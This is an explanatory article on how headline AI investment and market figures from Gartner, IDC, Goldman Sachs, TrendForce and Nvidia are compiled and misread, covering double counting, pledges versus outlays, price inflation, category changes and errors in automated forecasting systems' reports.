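# How headline AI investment figures are built, and how forecasters misread them

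## What AI investment figures measure and why forecasters use them

AI investment figures are estimates of how much money goes into artificial intelligence, or how much customers pay for it, over a given period. Research firms and consultancies sell them, banks send them to clients, governments cite them when announcing programmes, and technology companies publish their own in quarterly reports to shareholders. Press releases and news stories usually reduce each estimate to a single total, the headline figure. People who forecast AI progress rely on these totals because money pays for the chips that companies use to train and run AI models.

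Headline figures for 2026 run from about $720 billion to about $2.6 trillion. Gartner (2026), a research and advisory firm, published the largest in May. Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026) gives two more: the bank's own estimate for the world, and the consensus (the average of stock analysts' estimates) for the US hyperscalers, the largest operators of cloud services and data centers. Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* reports the latest total for nine cloud companies from TrendForce, a Taiwanese market research firm. The smallest, in *Follow the CAPEX* by the blogger Charles Fitzgerald (2026), adds up four companies' guidance, meaning their own statements of what they expect to spend. Several of these totals consist of capital expenditure (capex), the money a company spends on long-lived assets such as buildings,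 servers and chips.

| Total for 2026 | Where and when | What it adds up |
|---|---|---|
| $2.59 trillion | Gartner, May | What buyers worldwide spend on AI services, software, models, servers, chips and devices |
| $1 trillion | Goldman Sachs, August | AI-related investment worldwide by listed and private companies |
| $957 billion | TrendForce, in Telecompaper, October | All the capex of nine American and Chinese cloud companies |
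| $794 billion | Analyst consensus, in Goldman Sachs, August | All the capex that analysts expect from US hyperscalers |
| $720–740 billion | Company guidance, in Fitzgerald, October | All the capex that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect |

All five figures can be right at once. The guidance total is the sum of about $220 billion from Amazon, $195 to 205 billion from Google, $135 to 145 billion from Meta and $170 billion from Microsoft. The consensus is $54 to 74 billion higher. Goldman Sachs does not list the companies behind it, but a fifth company such as Oracle could account for much of the gap. TrendForce does include Oracle, along with ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu. Subtracting the guidance total from TrendForce's figure leaves more than $200 billion for those five companies. That is a lot, and some of it may come from a wider definition of capex than the one in the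 companies' guidance.

To estimate AI investment worldwide, Goldman Sachs economists subtracted the hyperscalers' 2022 level of spending and added spending by private companies and firms outside the US. By that measure, the $794 billion consensus is about $200 billion too low for the world and about $200 billion too high for the US, where Goldman Sachs expects $581 billion. A forecaster who quotes the consensus without saying which of the two it is meant to estimate could err in either direction.

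Gartner counts purchases. Its total includes $1.43 trillion of infrastructure, $453 billion of software and $586 billion of services, and little of the services spending goes to chips.

Some of the spread also comes from the date of each estimate, called its vintage, because forecasts can change within months. In January, Gartner (2026) forecast $2.53 trillion for 2026. In November, it forecast $4 trillion for 2027, 47.5% above 2026, which implies that its 2026 total had grown to roughly $2.7 trillion. TrendForce's forecast rose much more. Its *CSP CapEx to Soar Past US$520 Billion in 2026* (2025) covered eight companies, excluding ByteDance, but ByteDance alone cannot explain the $437 billion that the firm had added a year later.

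### The kinds of money behind the totals

The word "investment" covers several kinds of money, and one purchase can be counted under more than one of them. Suppose a venture capital fund puts $1 billion into a young AI company in exchange for shares. That is startup funding, and the company may hold the cash for years. When the company spends $600 million of it on renting servers from a cloud provider, it records the rent as operating spending, which covers running costs such as salaries and electricity, and the provider records the same $600 million as revenue. If the provider then buys more servers to meet the demand, it records the purchase as capex and the server maker records it as sales. An analyst who added up startup funding, cloud revenue, capex and server sales would count much of that billion several times.

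Market size is an estimate of all sales in a category in a year, and it depends almost entirely on which category is chosen. In July, Gartner (2026) put worldwide spending on AI models and platforms at $64 billion for 2026, up from $39 billion in 2025. Two months earlier, the same firm had published a figure of $2.59 trillion, about 40 times as large, and a headline writer could call either one "the AI market".

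A pledge is an announced intention to invest, which may or may not be backed by a contract or a government budget. An outlay is money paid in a given period. Company reports separate several stages between the two. In the quarter that ended in July 2026, the computer maker Dell took $60.9 billion of orders for AI servers and earned $16.4 billion of revenue from them. It finished the quarter with a $95 billion backlog, which is revenue under signed contracts that it had not yet earned. A news story could truthfully quote any of these figures, and EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers' 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026) quoted all three. The gap between commitments and spending can be even larger for buyers. Google's parent Alphabet spent $51.4 billion on capex in the third quarter and ended it with $924 billion of future purchase commitments, according to Fitzgerald. Those commitments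 equal four and a half years of capex at that quarter's pace.

Company guidance is closer to actual spending than pledges are, but it can also be wrong. Microsoft forecast more than $50 billion of capex for the September quarter and spent $45.2 billion, according to *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B* (Bishop, 2026).

An economic-impact estimate is a projection by economists, in dollars, of how much output or value the use of AI might add by some future year. Nobody has paid that money, so it cannot buy computing power, and forecasters should exclude it from lists of investment totals.

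### Flow, stock and prices

The $1 trillion from Goldman Sachs is a flow, the money that companies invest during one year. The bank's economists also give an accumulated total of about $1.8 trillion for AI investment since 2022 by the end of 2026. Fitzgerald's accumulated total is larger, over $2 trillion for only four companies, but it covers those companies' entire histories and includes capex for every purpose, warehouses as well as AI servers.

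A forecaster needs both kinds of number, for different jobs. The computing power that exists today depends on the stock of working equipment, and the flow determines how fast that stock grows. Accumulated spending is a poor stand-in for the stock, because equipment wears out or becomes obsolete:

stock at the end of the year = stock at the start + additions − retirements

Alphabet told investors that its servers and networking equipment generally have useful lives of six years, and its data centers seven to 40 years. So most of the servers counted in a lifetime total from 2018 are no longer in use, though the buildings are still standing.

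Readers can make a related mistake with totals that cover several future years. In October Gartner (2026) calculated that owners of AI data centers would need $8.5 trillion of revenue through 2030 to cover announced capital spending, financing costs and a 12% return. The figure measures revenue needed over several years, which the owners may never receive, so it would be a mistake to read it as one year's spending.

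Headline figures can also mislead because most are in current prices, the prices of the year in question, so a total can double while the quantity of equipment grows far less. An inflation-adjusted figure values every year's purchases at the prices of one base year. The difference between the two is small for ordinary goods over one or two years, but very large for AI equipment in 2026, mainly because of memory chips. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) puts the rise in contract prices for server memory at 64% in the second half of 2025 and about another 270% in 2026, and memory's share of the big cloud companies' 2026 capex at 47%.

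By a rough calculation, higher memory prices account for about half of the 106% rise in capex that TrendForce forecasts for 2026. Its forecast of $957 billion implies that capex was about $465 billion in 2025. If 47% of the 2026 money goes on memory, that is $450 billion. In April, Gartner (2026) expected average prices in 2026 to rise 125% for DRAM, the working memory of a server, and 234% for NAND flash, which stores data. At the smaller of those two rises, the same memory would have cost $200 billion in 2025. Total capex at 2025 prices would then be about $707 billion, a rise of 52%. This calculation mixes forecasts made on different dates and leaves all other prices unchanged. If anything, the 52% is probably too high, because by August Gartner (2026) had raised its forecast of 2026 memory revenue by about a third, from $633 billion to $837 billion, which suggests that prices were rising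 faster than it had expected.

Changes in server quality complicate the adjustment for prices. TrendForce expects revenue from AI servers to grow by more than 90% in 2027 and shipments by almost 36%, EconoTimes reports, implying that the average server will cost about 40% more. Part of that increase is inflation in component prices. The rest pays for machines that do more work, and forecasters should not deflate it away. The useful price for forecasting is therefore the price of a unit of computing power.

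### From money to forecast

Forecasters turn to money partly for want of anything better. The companies that train the most capable models, the frontier labs, seldom publish how much computing power they use, whereas companies listed on US stock exchanges report their capex every quarter and often give guidance for the rest of the year. And computing power matters because of what researchers call scaling laws: a model's errors tend to fall along a predictable curve as developers increase its size, its data and its training compute, the number of operations that its training takes. Many forecasts of AI progress extend the past growth of training compute and infer future abilities from it. The money enters at the far end of a chain:

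headline figure → AI outlay in one year → chips → computing power → training compute → forecast of AI progress

The middle of the chain is a multiplication. If *S* is the AI outlay in a year, *c* the share of it that buys chips, *p* the computing power that a dollar of chips supplies and *t* the share of computing power that goes to training, then

new computing power for training ≈ *S* × *c* × *p* × *t*

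Errors multiply along with everything else. An overestimate of 25% in each of the four factors makes the result 2.4 times too high.

Getting from the headline figure to *S* requires removing everything that is not an AI outlay in the year in question, which is a large part of Gartner's total. The share *c* is well below one, since data centers need land, buildings, cooling and power as well as chips. Alphabet spent about 65% of its third-quarter investment in technical infrastructure on servers and networking, and the rest on data centers. Chip makers' sales offer a check on these estimates. Gartner attributes 36.5% of the $1.56 trillion of worldwide chip revenue in 2026 to AI data centers, or about $570 billion, a little over half of Goldman Sachs's global investment total. Spending and chip deliveries also happen at different times. Fitzgerald links a $5 billion cut in Microsoft's guidance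 to late deliveries of capacity from third parties, and some buyers now pay suppliers in advance to secure scarce parts, so an outlay in 2026 may not become working computing power until 2027.

The factor *p* reflects the memory prices above, since a dollar buys less computing power when chips cost more. As for *t*, a growing share of the world's computing power goes to serving users rather than training models. In August, Gartner (2026) forecast that customers who rent AI computing from cloud companies would spend $23.3 billion on inference (running finished models) and $19 billion on training in 2026. That 55 to 45 split covers only rented capacity. Companies that own their data centers may divide their capacity quite differently, so the split is weak evidence about the frontier labs' largest training runs.

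The final link, from training compute to progress, is the weakest, because better algorithms produce more capable models with the same computing power. No investment total measures those algorithmic improvements directly.

Forecasters who extrapolate care more about growth rates than levels, and the choice of headline figure affects growth rates even more. Gartner's May total grows 47% in 2026, and TrendForce's capex total grows 106%. Held for three years, the Gartner rate multiplies spending by 3.2 and the TrendForce rate by 8.7, though TrendForce itself expects growth to slow to 60% in 2027. One way to think about the limit on growth is to measure AI investment as a share of world economic output, which Goldman Sachs puts at 0.9% in 2026, 1.3% in 2027 and 1.4% in 2028. On that path nearly all the rapid growth in spending is over by 2028, and computing power could then keep growing at its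 old pace only if the price of chips relative to their performance fell much faster than before. The path is an extrapolation, though, and the bank's own strategists think the analyst consensus for 2027 is too low.

A forecaster can work through the chain for a headline figure in seven steps. The first five establish *S*, the sixth establishes *c* and *p*, and the seventh deals with *t* and the link to AI progress.

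1. Trace the figure to the document that first published it, and note its vintage.
2. Find out what it counts, which depends on whether a consultancy, a company or a public body compiled it.
3. Separate public money from private pledges.
4. Take out money that enters the total more than once as it passes between companies or budgets.
5. Put a multi-year total on a yearly basis.
6. Convert the yearly outlay into computing power.
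7. Judge how far the result should move a forecast of AI progress, given how earlier projections of the same kind turned out.

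## Tracing a figure back to its first source

Most headline figures reach a forecaster at second or third hand. The forecaster traces a figure by following the citations back to whoever produced it. The original document gives the date, the exact wording, the kinds of spending and the countries covered, the period, and who paid for the work or stood to gain from a large total. The forecaster then reads forward from it and notes what each retelling dropped. Short qualifiers such as "this year", "up to", "expects" and "worldwide" are the most easily lost, and losing any of them can change what the number means.

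### A one-year budget beside a four-year pledge

Even careful documents leave out these words. More than 100 experts, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, helped produce the *International AI Safety Report*, one of the main references for governments on AI risk. In its 2026 edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues argue that the computing power behind each leading model could keep growing at its recent pace until about 2030. As evidence that companies are paying for this, they write that Meta and OpenAI "have announced plans to spend $65 billion and $500 billion respectively".

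For Meta, they cite a Reuters story from January 2025 whose headline includes the words "up to $65 Billion This Year", so the figure is the top of one company's capex budget for 2025. For OpenAI, they cite a data page by the research group Epoch AI. The $500 billion figure also dates from January 2025, when OpenAI announced that a new company called Stargate "intends to invest" that sum in the United States over four years. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026), a paper on the world's total computing capacity, lists the consortium's members as OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and MGX, so the money was never meant to come from OpenAI alone.

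Spread evenly, Stargate's pledge comes to $125 billion a year, a little under twice Meta's budget, but the sentence as printed makes it look nearly eight times as large. The Meta figure was also out of date when the 2026 edition appeared in February. Meta had raised its 2025 guidance to $64–72 billion by August 2025, and its 2026 guidance is higher than Stargate's yearly average.

The mismatch does little harm to Bengio and colleagues' argument, which needs only that companies are investing heavily. But it would distort a forecast that added the two amounts or used them to rank the companies. Elsewhere, the same chapter describes announced data center investments as "more than $100 billion" and as "hundreds of billions". Both descriptions are true, but readers would get quite different senses of scale depending on which one they copied.

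*The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* keeps the four years and the consortium but calls the $500 billion a "commitment" and then includes it in a sum of "committed capital". The other project it names is Terafab, a chip-making venture of Elon Musk's companies with an initial investment of $55 billion and a projected total of $119 billion. The paper thus counts an intention and a projection as capital already committed.

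### Nvidia's $600 billion

On Nvidia's earnings call of 27 August 2025, chief executive Jensen Huang said several times that the four largest hyperscalers' capital expenditure was about $600 billion a year, twice what it had been two years earlier. That call is the first source for the figure. Its official transcript, *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), is easy to misdate because Nvidia's fiscal year runs almost a year ahead of the calendar year.

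Two days later, SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang claims $600B in annual capital spending* (2025) compared the claim with what the four companies had told investors. Amazon was spending at a rate of more than $118 billion a year, while Google expected to spend $85 billion, Microsoft about $80 billion and Meta $64–72 billion, for a total of about $350 billion. Some reports put Microsoft's spending as high as $121 billion for its next fiscal year, which would bring the total to just under $400 billion. Analysts who also counted Oracle reached a total of $417 billion.

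SiliconANGLE offered several possible reasons for the gap. Huang might have projected a recent quarter's pace forward, known more than the public did about his customers' plans, or wanted the market to look as large as possible. When asked, Nvidia said the $600 billion represented data center infrastructure spending by the whole industry, not only by the top cloud companies. That leaves about $250 billion a year for everyone else, which SiliconANGLE did not break down. *Jensen Claims $600B in Annual CAPEX Spend*, published by SiliconANGLE's sister firm theCUBE Research, is the same article with the possible reasons but without Nvidia's explanation.

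Three months later, the same $600 billion had a different meaning. In Nvidia's *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), held in November, it was roughly what analysts expected the top cloud companies to spend on capex in 2026, over $200 billion more than they had expected at the start of the year. The Stack, a technology news site, reported the forecast as fact in *Jensen Huang*, writing that the companies "will plough" the money into their data centers. Alpha Spread, an investment research site, called it "current" capex, although the forecast was for the following year.

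| Version of the $600 billion | Whose spending | Period | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang, August 2025 | Four largest hyperscalers | Current yearly rate | Statement of fact |
| Nvidia's reply to SiliconANGLE | The whole industry | Current yearly rate | Statement of fact |
| Nvidia, November 2025 | Top cloud companies | 2026 | Analysts' expectation |
| The Stack | Top cloud companies | 2026 | Statement about the future |
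| Alpha Spread | Top cloud companies | "Current" | Statement of fact |

The growth rate depends heavily on which version a forecaster starts from. The same four companies' 2026 guidance of $720–740 billion is a one-year rise of 20–23% from Huang's $600 billion, but more than double the roughly $350 billion in their own 2025 guidance. The 2026 totals also make Huang's claim look correct, or even low, although it was far too high for the companies and the year he gave.

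Nvidia's later figures are better labelled. In its August *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), Nvidia put the expected capex of the top five hyperscalers at nearly $800 billion in 2026 and $1.3 trillion in 2027. But a chart that joined these figures to the 2025 claim would mix five companies with four, and expectations with a supposed running total.

Another number from the August 2025 call changed even more. According to a summary by VectorShift, Huang described AI infrastructure as a $3–4 trillion opportunity over five years, which averages $600–800 billion a year. In November, Nvidia executives were citing $3–4 trillion in annual spending by the end of the decade, according to Fortune's *Nvidia blows past revenue targets and forecasts continued strong demand* (2025). Nvidia may have raised its projection, but a writer who quotes "$3–4 trillion" without saying whether it is an annual or a five-year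 figure leaves readers to choose between yearly rates that differ about five-fold.

### The UN's $4.8 trillion market

UNCTAD, the United Nations body for trade and development, projects that the AI market will grow from $189 billion in 2023 to $4.8 trillion in 2033. News stories naturally credit the figure to the UN, which gives it authority, but UNCTAD compiled its market sizes from the reports of market-research firms rather than measuring AI sales itself. Those firms decided which products count as AI. Tracing the figure to its source therefore means following it back to their reports and the customers who pay for them.

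Simple arithmetic helps to place UNCTAD's figure before the trace is complete. Growth of 25-fold in ten years is about 38% a year, and at that steady rate the market would be worth about $500 billion in 2026. Gartner's broad total for that year, $2.59 trillion, is about five times as large and already more than half of what UNCTAD projects for 2033. Gartner's $64 billion for models and platforms is about an eighth of that $500 billion. So UNCTAD's category lies somewhere between Gartner's two, or its starting point is too old, or both. A forecaster therefore cannot apply UNCTAD's 38% growth rate to Gartner's base, still less to capex.

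The same check can expose a problem within a single announcement. In October 2023 the research firm IDC (2023) forecast that spending on generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, would rise from almost $16 billion in 2023 to $143 billion in 2027. Its stated growth rate of 73.3% a year fits those amounts. IDC later raised the amounts to $19.4 billion and $151.1 billion and gave a rate of 85.9% for the same period, but the new amounts imply only about 67% a year. At 85.9%, spending would grow about twelvefold in four years, while the amounts IDC gave grow less than eightfold. Anyone who copied only the rate would have no way to notice the mismatch. IDC may have calculated the rate from a different base.

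### Why the numbers spread

Research firms publish their totals for free and charge for the detail. IDC's October 2023 announcement refers readers to a numbered report on the market and defines overall AI spending in a note below the main text. Under that definition, an application counts only if it could not function without its AI component. A journalist can quote IDC's total correctly without having read the definition.

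Neil Pollock and Robin Williams, who study how organisations buy and sell technology, examined this business in *The Business of Expectations* (2010). They call industry analysts such as Gartner "promissory organizations" because they sell knowledge about the future. Pollock and Williams found that some of these firms' predictions shape what suppliers build and customers buy, but many others have little effect.

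The sociology of expectations studies how claims about a technology's future affect people's behaviour in the present. Introducing the field in *The Sociology of Expectations in Science and Technology*, Mads Borup and colleagues (2006) describe expectations as a way to attract investment, give projects legitimacy and define who should do what. On this view, a projection can do these things without being accurate. A startup founder, a minister and a chip supplier can all use the same market total to justify a plan, and the total becomes more useful to each of them once the others have heard of it.

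There is a good case for this kind of coordination, because a shared projection, even a rough one, reduces the risk that companies and governments plan for different futures. On Nvidia's August 2025 call, an analyst put the time from silicon wafer to finished server rack at 12 months, so suppliers have to expand before firm orders arrive. A memory maker that builds for a boom while a power company plans for a slump will lose money, and so will a government that approves data centers without enough electricity to run them.

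The same mechanism makes the projection weaker evidence for a forecaster. If firms expand because they believe a number, the spending that follows is partly a result of the number, so it does not independently confirm it. Ten articles that repeat one projection are still one observation, so the number of separate first sources matters much more than the number of places where a figure appears.

### Automated forecasters take in the same figures

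AI systems that search the web and write forecasts also repeat figures from other sources. In an example from *FinanceHarness* (2026), a system for automated financial research, one search returned the headline "Big Tech's AI Spending to Reach $725 Billion in 2026". The amount is close to the four-company guidance total above, which covers all capex, so "AI spending" is probably too narrow a label. The system then searched for the quarterly results of chip, server and power-equipment makers, which are much nearer to first sources. *Mind2Report* (2026) is a system that writes commercial analyses. One of its sample reports cites a projected market size for AI accelerators, the specialised chips that run AI models, as a sign of explosive growth.

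Cheng, Richardson and Chin (2026), in *Analytica*, built a system that splits a question into smaller claims, has AI agents estimate the probability of each one, and combines the estimates as a weighted sum. On 736 questions about markets and politics, its best version chose the best option 71% of the time, against 48% for random choice. A sample report in the paper, written as of June 2024, is about whether buying Nvidia shares and holding them for a year is the best choice. One of its supporting claims is that demand for generative AI computing will grow by more than 50% a year through 2025. The report names three research firms as sources for this claim, so a reader can check them, but it gives no links.

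| Source named in the sample | Growth rate it is credited with | Closest forecast from that source |
|---|---|---|
| IDC, 2023 | 56% a year, AI infrastructure | 73.3% a year to 2027, all spending on generative AI |
| Gartner, 2023 | 52% a year, capex of enterprises and hyperscalers | 20.9% in 2023 and 25.6% in 2024, AI chip revenue |
| McKinsey, 2024 | Over 50% a year, generative AI computing budgets | Several scenarios for generative AI's effect on chip demand |

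The sample's IDC and Gartner rates do not match the published forecasts checked here. The Gartner (2023) forecast implies growth of about 22% a year in AI chip revenue from 2023 to 2027. Days before the sample's date, Gartner (2024) raised its growth rate for 2024 to 33%. IDC (2025) later expected AI infrastructure spending to grow by about 21–35% a year, depending on the region. McKinsey's *Generative AI*, the closest match for the third rate, gives scenarios, whereas the sample gives a single number. The rates may come from reports that only paying clients can read, so the mismatch does not prove that the system made them up, but a forecaster should still treat them as unsourced.

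Cheng and colleagues' sample also assigns Nvidia's $24 billion guidance to the wrong quarter. It treats the figure as guidance for the next quarter and calculates 50% growth from it, but in the sentence it quotes, Nvidia describes $24 billion as its outlook for the quarter just ended.

These errors barely change the final answer. The system gave the claim about demand a probability of 0.90, but that number is multiplied by weights of 0.40, 0.25 and 0.20, so only a fiftieth of any change in it reaches the conclusion. Cutting the claim's probability to 0.50 would lower the final probability from 0.872 to 0.864. The claim also had stronger support than the three forecasts, since Nvidia's data center revenue had just grown 427% in a year. But the same errors would matter more in a forecast with fewer inputs, such as one that multiplies current spending by a growth rate.

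FutureSearch, a company that publishes automated forecasts with citations, treats announced totals more cautiously. It estimates how much computing capacity AI companies will have by the end of 2028, measured by the electricity it draws. For Thinking Machines Lab, a startup, it starts from a March 2026 agreement with Nvidia to "deploy at least one gigawatt" of computers. Its median estimate is 0.7 gigawatts because it expects financing and construction delays to keep some of that capacity from being ready in time. In its forecast for AMI Labs, Yann LeCun's company, it excluded a one-gigawatt plan that belongs to AM Intelligence Labs, an unrelated division of an Indian energy group.

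## How consultancies build AI spending and market totals

A forecaster who follows an AI market total back to its origin usually arrives at a research firm or a consultancy. Such a firm starts by choosing the kinds of product that will count as AI. It collects vendors' sales of each kind, decides how much of a partly AI product to include, fills the gaps with surveys, and projects each category forward at its own growth rate. The total for one year is a sum over the categories:

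total = sum of (vendor sales in the category × AI share of the category)

The firm's researchers choose most of the shares themselves, as well as the categories.

### Vendor sales and their gaps

Gartner (2026) bases its forecast of all IT spending on the sales of more than a thousand vendors, supplemented by secondary sources. Its AI forecast also counts money that vendors receive, as the analyst John-David Lovelock explained in The Next Platform's *Dicing, Slicing, And Augmenting Gartner's AI Spending Forecast* (2025). The line for rented AI computing covers only what cloud companies earn from customers. It excludes Google's use of its own servers to run its Gemini models, and Gartner counts Microsoft's income from its Copilot assistant under email and document software. Gartner put rented AI computing at only $18 billion in 2025, and readers can infer almost nothing from that figure about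 how much computing power the cloud companies have.

Many vendors never disclose how much of their revenue comes from AI. In *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue*, Dubach (2026) examined 68 vendors. Four reported AI revenue as a segment in regulatory filings, 20 gave a dollar figure on an earnings call, and 17 mentioned AI revenue without a figure. For the other 27, Dubach had to rely on press releases, executives' remarks and outside estimates. Research firms use surveys to fill the same gaps. IDC, for example, combines data on vendors' market shares with surveys of resellers and records of corporate purchasing.

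### The AI share of a phone

In September 2025, Gartner (2025) put worldwide AI spending for that year at $1.479 trillion. The largest of its nine categories was smartphones with generative AI, at $298 billion, and PCs with AI features added another $90 billion. Gartner counted these devices at full price. As Dubach notes, a $1,200 phone with an AI camera filter adds $1,200 to the total. Lovelock has acknowledged that buyers mostly get the AI with the product rather than specifically choosing it.

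The choice of share matters a lot. If *a* is the AI share of a device's price, Gartner's total for 2025, in billions of dollars, is

total = 1,090 + 389 × *a*

At a share of 10% the total would be $1.13 trillion, which is 24% lower, although nobody's purchases would have changed.

When AI products are counted at full price, replacing old products also counts as growth in AI spending. In Gartner's September table, spending on AI phones and PCs rises by $149 billion in 2026. In its July 2026 forecast of IT spending, sales of all devices rise by $78 billion. If both forecasts are right, at least $71 billion of the growth in AI devices comes from people who would have bought a phone or PC anyway and now get one with an AI label. The $71 billion is approximate because the forecasts were made ten months apart.

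Software shows the same pattern. Gartner's two AI software lines grew by $158 billion in 2025, slightly more than its estimate of roughly $155 billion for the growth in all software spending. The Next Platform explains that as vendors add AI functions to existing products, the revenue from those products moves into the AI category. A forecaster who reads the doubling of AI software as a doubling of demand for AI would be counting many subscription renewals as new demand.

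### How much of the rise came from new categories

In January 2026, Gartner published a new table with totals of $1.757 trillion for 2025 and $2.528 trillion for 2026. The 2025 total was $278 billion higher than in the September edition, four months earlier. The table below groups the categories of both editions for comparison, in billions of dollars. The grouping assumes that the January lines for cybersecurity, data and development platforms correspond to parts of September's software lines.

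| Group | 2025, September edition | 2025, January edition | Change | Share of January's 2026 total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI infrastructure, including devices | 884 | 965 | +81 | 54.1% |
| AI services | 283 | 439 | +157 | 23.3% |
| Software, cybersecurity, platforms and data | 298 | 338 | +40 | 21.6% |
| AI models | 14 | 14 | 0 | 1.0% |
| Total | 1,479 | 1,757 | +278 | 100% |

Services account for more than half of the rise, and a wider definition explains nearly all of that part. *Market Opportunity Map* (Fieselmann, Healey and colleagues, 2026), a Gartner study published eight days after the January table, forecasts that "direct" AI services will grow 14.7% a year for five years and reach $516 billion by 2029. That implies $260 billion for 2024, almost the same as the $259 billion in September's services line for that year. So the September line included only direct services, in which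 a customer hires an outside firm to plan, build or run AI systems.

Gartner's *AI Services Buyers Need Your Help* forecasts $478 billion for AI services by 2028, but the January line already reaches $761 billion in 2027, so it must include spending that the other forecast leaves out. That spending is probably on indirect services, which Gibson (2026), in *AI spend soars to unprecedented levels*, describes as smaller projects that help customers use the AI features of software they already have.

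A second calculation gives almost the same amount. According to Software Strategies Blog's *Gartner's $5.95 trillion AI forecast* (2026), which describes the July edition that Gartner sells to clients, indirect services grow 34.5% a year and direct services 15.7%, and together they reach $1.25 trillion in 2030. If that growth starts from the $436 billion that Gartner's May table gives for all AI services in 2025, about $148 billion of the 2025 total was indirect, compared with the $157 billion rise in the services line.

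New categories therefore account for at least half of the $278 billion. The other $121 billion is harder to divide. In May, Gartner's infrastructure group included network equipment for AI, which had no line in September's table. Cybersecurity, at $26 billion, was also new as a separate line. Gartner has not published how much of each was already in the older categories, so changed estimates could explain between almost none and a little under half of the rise.

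A forecaster who mixes the two editions gets a growth rate that is much too high. Spending rises 71% from the September edition's total for 2025 to the January edition's total for 2026, compared with 44% using only the January edition and 37% using only the September edition.

Most of the frontier labs' income must be in lines other than the one for AI models, despite that line's name. The line is $26 billion, or 1% of January's total for 2026. But OpenAI alone was earning at a rate of about $25 billion a year in early 2026, according to one of the estimates Dubach collected, and Anthropic at about $19 billion. The Next Platform thinks that Gartner counts sales of access to models through programming interfaces as AI services.

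### Revisions after January

By November 2026 the total for 2026 had risen by another $218 billion, to $2.746 trillion, according to the table reproduced in IT之家's *Gartner预测：2027年全球人工智能支出将突破4万亿美元* (2026), a Chinese news report. About 90% of that rise is in infrastructure, while services fell slightly. So the 2026 revisions came mostly from changed estimates, unlike the jump between September and January. Higher memory prices also contributed. Gartner names them as one of two causes of the growth it expects in AI server spending in 2027.

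The forecast for 2027 moved even more. Software Strategies Blog's *Gartner forecasts agentic AI will overtake chatbot spending by 2027* (2026) compares three client editions of Gartner's forecast. Between December 2025 and October 2026, Gartner raised its 2027 figure for AI servers by 79.5%, from $533 billion to $957 billion. Its forecast for growth in total AI spending in 2027 was 36% in July and had risen to 47.5% by November.

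By contrast, Gartner's figures for securing AI systems were identical in all three editions for every year they share. As the blog points out, Gartner may have settled its view of that market or may not have looked at it again, so an unchanged number in a new edition is not fresh evidence.

Growth rates can also rise because a firm has lowered its estimate of the past. In May, Gartner expected spending on AI models to grow 110% in 2026, and in July it raised the rate to 117%. The blog calls this the strangest revision in the update, since Gartner had cut its forecast of the dollars spent on models over the whole period. The rate rose mostly because Gartner lowered its figure for 2025 by a larger percentage than its figure for 2026. In May, the figures were $15.5 billion for 2025 and $32.6 billion for 2026. The July growth rates for models, for platforms and for the two together imply that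 model spending was about $13 billion in 2025 and will be $28 billion in 2026. Measured from May's figure for 2025, the new forecast for 2026 is a rise of only 81%.

Gartner changed its categories again in July. It moved agents that work across several vendors' software out of the software line and added consumer agents and assistants for the first time. The consumer products added $133 billion to its total for 2030 but very little to its total for 2026. A change of category can therefore distort a long-range growth rate while barely changing the current year's figure.

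### Gartner beside IDC and Menlo Ventures

Dubach's report compares Gartner's September total with two other published figures for 2025 and adds a fourth by summing the AI revenue that individual vendors disclose.

| Estimate for 2025 | Total | What it covers | Main method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gartner | $1,479 billion | Products and services with AI in them, worldwide, including phones and PCs | Vendors' sales |
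| IDC | $307 billion | AI software, services and hardware for organisations, worldwide | Vendor shares and surveys |
| Sum of vendors, by Dubach | $100–135 billion | Disclosed AI revenue, worldwide, without chip sales | Company disclosures |
| Menlo Ventures | $37 billion | Generative AI bought by US companies | Survey of 495 buyers |

The largest total is 40 times the smallest. Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm, ran its survey in November 2025 and checked the results against vendors' disclosures. Its total leaves out spending on chips, on running models in the cloud, and on AI features in existing software. IDC also publishes a separate series for AI infrastructure, nearly all of it servers, which came to $318 billion in 2025. Adding that to IDC's $307 billion total would count some of the same hardware twice.

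Dubach argues that all four figures are correct for what they measure, and tries to show this by subtracting from Gartner's total step by step until Menlo's remains. The argument about scope is sound, but the individual subtractions are much less reliable.

The starting 2025 total was already out of date. Dubach describes Gartner's January release as a forecast for 2026 that did not revise 2025, but the table in that release restates the 2025 total as $1.757 trillion. With that total, the spread is 47-fold.

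The first subtraction, from Gartner's $1,479 billion to IDC's $307 billion, has to remove about $1,171 billion. Dubach's main report subtracts $389 billion of devices, $282 billion of services, $268 billion of servers and $232 billion of software and other items, which add up to that amount. But $282 billion is nearly all of Gartner's services line, even though services make up about 24% of IDC's total. The web version, which Dubach updated in August, subtracts "roughly $200B" for services. That is more plausible, but it reduces the total deductions to $1,089 billion and leaves $82 billion of the gap unexplained.

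IDC's own mix of spending offers a way to redo this step. Dubach reports it as 57% software, 24% hardware and 24% services. Those shares add up to 105%, so at least one of them is off, and the rebuilt IDC total comes out $16 billion too high. In billions of dollars:

| Group | Gartner | IDC, from its mix | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-center hardware and rented computing | 495 | 74 | 421 |
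| Phones and PCs | 389 | 0 | 389 |
| Services | 283 | 74 | 209 |
| Software and models | 312 | 175 | 137 |
| Total | 1,479 | 323 | 1,156 |

In this version, the largest difference between Gartner's and IDC's totals is in data-center hardware, where Gartner also counts many chips twice, once on their own and again inside servers. Dubach ranks phones and PCs as the largest difference. Removing them from Gartner's total still leaves $1,090 billion, more than three times IDC's total, so a forecaster relying on Dubach's ranking might wrongly expect the two totals to be close after that adjustment.

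The next gap, between IDC's total and the sum of vendors, is $184 billion. Dubach attributes it to resellers' margins, consulting, regional price differences and undisclosed revenue, and gives a range for each. The ranges add up to between $135 billion and $195 billion, so they could explain the gap, but they would also fit many other totals. The sum of vendors also includes annualised sales from early 2026, while the other three figures are for 2025. Because revenue is growing so fast, this makes the sum too large for a comparison within one year.

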